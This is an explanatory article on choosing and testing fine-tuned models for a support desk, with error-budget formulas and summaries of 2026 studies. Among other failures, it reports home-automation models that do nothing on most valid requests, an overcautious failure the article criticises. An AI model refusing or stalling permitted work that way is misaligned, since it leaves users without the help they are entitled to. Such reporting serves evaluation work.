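Adapting a model to a company's field usually means teaching it names it has never seen. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Llama-2-7B-chat, a model from 2023, on 1,260 questions and answers about a software library. The model correctly answered about 80 percent of test questions that were very similar to the training ones.

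The researchers then tested whether the model had learned 39 functions and settings that were new to it. They moved each name to the next test only if the model had passed the previous test.

| Test | Names that reveal their purpose | Uncommon names |
|---|---|---|
| Names tested | 23 | 16 |
| Model describes the function correctly | 20 | 3 |
| Model gives the name when told what the function does | 9 | 0 |
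| Model picks the name from five similar ones | 1 | – |

The model's retrieval rate for uncommon names was 0 percent, but this is based on only 16 names, of which three reached the test. It seemed to do better with names such as "cancel_job", but it could have guessed what these did from the words. When it had to choose among five similar names, it was right for one of nine, while random guessing would get about two right.

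Porwal and colleagues tested only one model size, so their results do not show whether a larger model would have learned more. But their dataset is close in size to the support desk's 2,000 tickets. A model trained on those tickets could answer familiar questions well and still fail to identify which of the company's products has a certain feature.

### Requests that have no right answer

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on 270 programming requests that are impossible to fulfil, where the right response is to say so. Some were for algorithms that cannot exist, and others named packages that nobody has published. The models had no training for this task, so the results give a baseline for how often models of different sizes fabricate.

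| Model size | All requests | Impossible in theory | Nonexistent packages and features | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B (4 models) | 77% | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14B to 32B (8 models) | 51% | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B and above (5 models) | 40% | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models fabricated less on average, but the four smallest models were also among the oldest. Within the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the 7B model fabricated on 69 percent of requests and the 32B model on 37 percent, which supports an effect of size. OpenAI's gpt-oss models showed no such difference, with the 20B and 120B versions both at 46 percent. However, these are mixture-of-experts models that use 3.6B and 5.1B parameters per token, so they differ less in effective size than in total parameters.

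Size helped least with nonexistent packages that sounded real. The study's largest model (671B parameters) fabricated on every request for a nonexistent JavaScript or Rust package. Attackers can register the names that models invent, so a programmer who installs such a package may install malicious code. Dasu and colleagues recommend checking package names against official registries whatever the model's size. A registry check would still miss some fabrications, because in 18 percent of those about nonexistent packages and features, the code itself used only real components and the false claim was in a comment, a name or the explanation.

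Models rarely made the opposite mistake here, with only one wrongful refusal in 1,547 responses to solvable requests. It was common when Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tested prompted models in a working home-automation system. Qwen3.5 4B did nothing for 73 percent of the requests that it should have carried out. The 0.8B model did nothing for every request, which gave it a perfect score on requests for devices that the building did not have. Gemma 4 E2B operated another device in 87 percent of those impossible cases, and Qwen3.5 2B did so in 67 percent.

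Limiting a model's output to valid names would not have prevented most of the wrong actions. Of the 70 commands that models issued for impossible requests, 53 named a real device, but not the one the user had asked for. A support desk could have the same problem if a customer asked about a plan the company doesn't sell and the model described the terms of one it does sell.

### A worked error budget

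As an illustration, suppose that the support desk receives 10,000 queries, 5 percent of them unlike anything in the models' training data. The small model gets 4 percent of the familiar queries wrong and fabricates an answer to 80 percent of the unfamiliar ones. The larger model's rates are 3 and 50 percent.

| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 9,500 familiar queries | 380 | 285 |
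| Errors on 500 unfamiliar queries | 400 | 250 |
| Total errors | 780 | 535 |

The larger model would prevent 245 errors in 10,000 queries, but a test on held-back tickets would show a gap of one percentage point, which suggests about 100. The test would also not reveal the 400 errors on unfamiliar queries, which are just over half of the small model's total.

In general, with N queries, a share q of them unfamiliar, and error rates of e_in on familiar queries and e_out on unfamiliar ones,

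$$\text{errors} = N\big[(1-q)\,e_{\text{in}} + q\,e_{\text{out}}\big]$$

The result depends heavily on q, the share of queries that are unfamiliar. The larger model would prevent 129 errors if 1 percent of queries were unfamiliar and 680 if 20 percent were. The rates of 80 and 50 percent are roughly similar to those Dasu and colleagues found, but their requests were deliberately impossible. Real unfamiliar queries may be easier, so a company needs to measure its own rates.

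Measuring the rate on unfamiliar queries takes few questions. Testing each model on about 50 would give the company a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference between 50 and 80 percent. To have the same chance of detecting the difference between 3 and 4 percent on familiar tickets, it would need to test each model on about 7,100.

### Testing before and after training

The company could compare its two candidates as follows.

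1. Estimate q by reading a few hundred recent queries and counting those unlike the training data. If 15 of 300 are unfamiliar, the true share is probably between 3 and 8 percent.
2. Build two main test sets before training. One should contain held-back tickets, preferably from a later month than the training data. The other should contain 50 to 100 unfamiliar questions about new products, in other formats, or with no right answer, along with similar questions that do have one. The impossible questions should sound routine, because the models in Dasu and colleagues' study caught 86 percent of misspelled package names but only 6 percent of correctly spelled fictional JavaScript ones.
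3. Test both models before training, with a carefully written prompt that includes the company's policies. This gives a baseline for later damage, and it may show that the larger model does not need fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tune both models with several seeds, at learning rates that preserve old abilities as well as teach the new task, and with replay if old abilities still suffer.
5. Repeat the tests, and add a few on unrelated abilities and conduct. Count wrong answers, fabrications and needless refusals separately.
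6. Put the measured rates into the error formula.

Reading a few dozen outputs is also worthwhile. It would have shown that the cheque reader always gave the same date and that the smallest home-automation model never took any action.

For a few very common questions, the company could also sample many answers from the same model. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (Ricco, Onofri and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten untuned models of up to 32B parameters and found that true answers to a question resembled each other more than false ones. With labels for 30 to 50 answers, the paper's method could sort the rest into true and false with an F1 above 0.9. The method applies only to questions that the model sometimes gets right.

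### Retrieval, abstention or a larger model

Retrieval means searching the company's documents for relevant passages and adding them to the prompt. To test whether it would help, the company can take the questions the model got wrong and paste in the right passage by hand. If most of the errors disappear, the model was missing facts, and retrieval is probably a better remedy than more training. Retrieval also avoids training new facts into the weights, which can damage facts already stored there. If the errors remain, the model cannot use the passage properly, and the company should consider different training examples or a larger model.

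When no document contains the answer, retrieval can't help, and the model needs a way to decline and pass the query to a person. The examples that train it to decline should use questions it can't answer itself, rather than questions another model can't answer. The training data should also include similar questions that it should answer, or the model may become as unhelpful as the overcautious home-automation models.

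Another option is a separate filter that spots unfamiliar queries. Suppose it catches 80 percent of them in the worked example and wrongly flags 2 percent of the familiar ones. It would flag 590 of the 10,000 queries. If staff answered these correctly, the small model's errors would fall from 780 to about 450, fewer than the larger model makes alone. If the flagged queries went to the larger model instead, about 660 errors would remain, because that model also fabricates answers to half of the unfamiliar ones.

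The filter can be a simple cut-off on the model's confidence. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a fine-tuned RoBERTa model sorted survey responses by topic and passed those it classified with confidence below 0.5 to GPT-3.5, which is much older than today's models. The combination reached an F1 of 97.5 percent at 4.4 percent of the cost of using GPT-3.5 for everything. But a model can be confidently wrong about inputs unlike its training data, so the company should check the cut-off on unfamiliar questions.

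A larger model is worth its running cost if the errors it prevents would cost more. Patel and colleagues suggest first ruling out models that are too inaccurate, too slow or unacceptable for legal or policy reasons, then choosing the cheapest of the rest. With the cost of errors added, their formula becomes

$$\text{total cost} = C_{\text{dev}} + T\big[V(c_{\text{inf}} + e\,h) + c_{\text{fixed}}\big]$$

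C_dev is the development cost, T the number of months, V the number of queries per month, c_inf the running cost per query and c_fixed any fixed monthly cost, such as renting a processor. The added term multiplies the error rate, e, by the average cost of an error, h. If the larger model in the example cost $50 more per 10,000 queries, preventing each error would cost about 20 cents. Someone who used the one-point gap from the familiar test would estimate 50 cents per error prevented, and might wrongly reject the larger model.

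The company may also need the larger model for only part of the work. Kasnesis and colleagues ran their home-automation system with local models for routine steps and a large commercial model only for planning and writing code. Excluding three cases that failed for reasons unrelated to the models, the system handled 39 of 43 requests correctly. Using the large model for every step produced the same number of correct results but cost more than three times as much.
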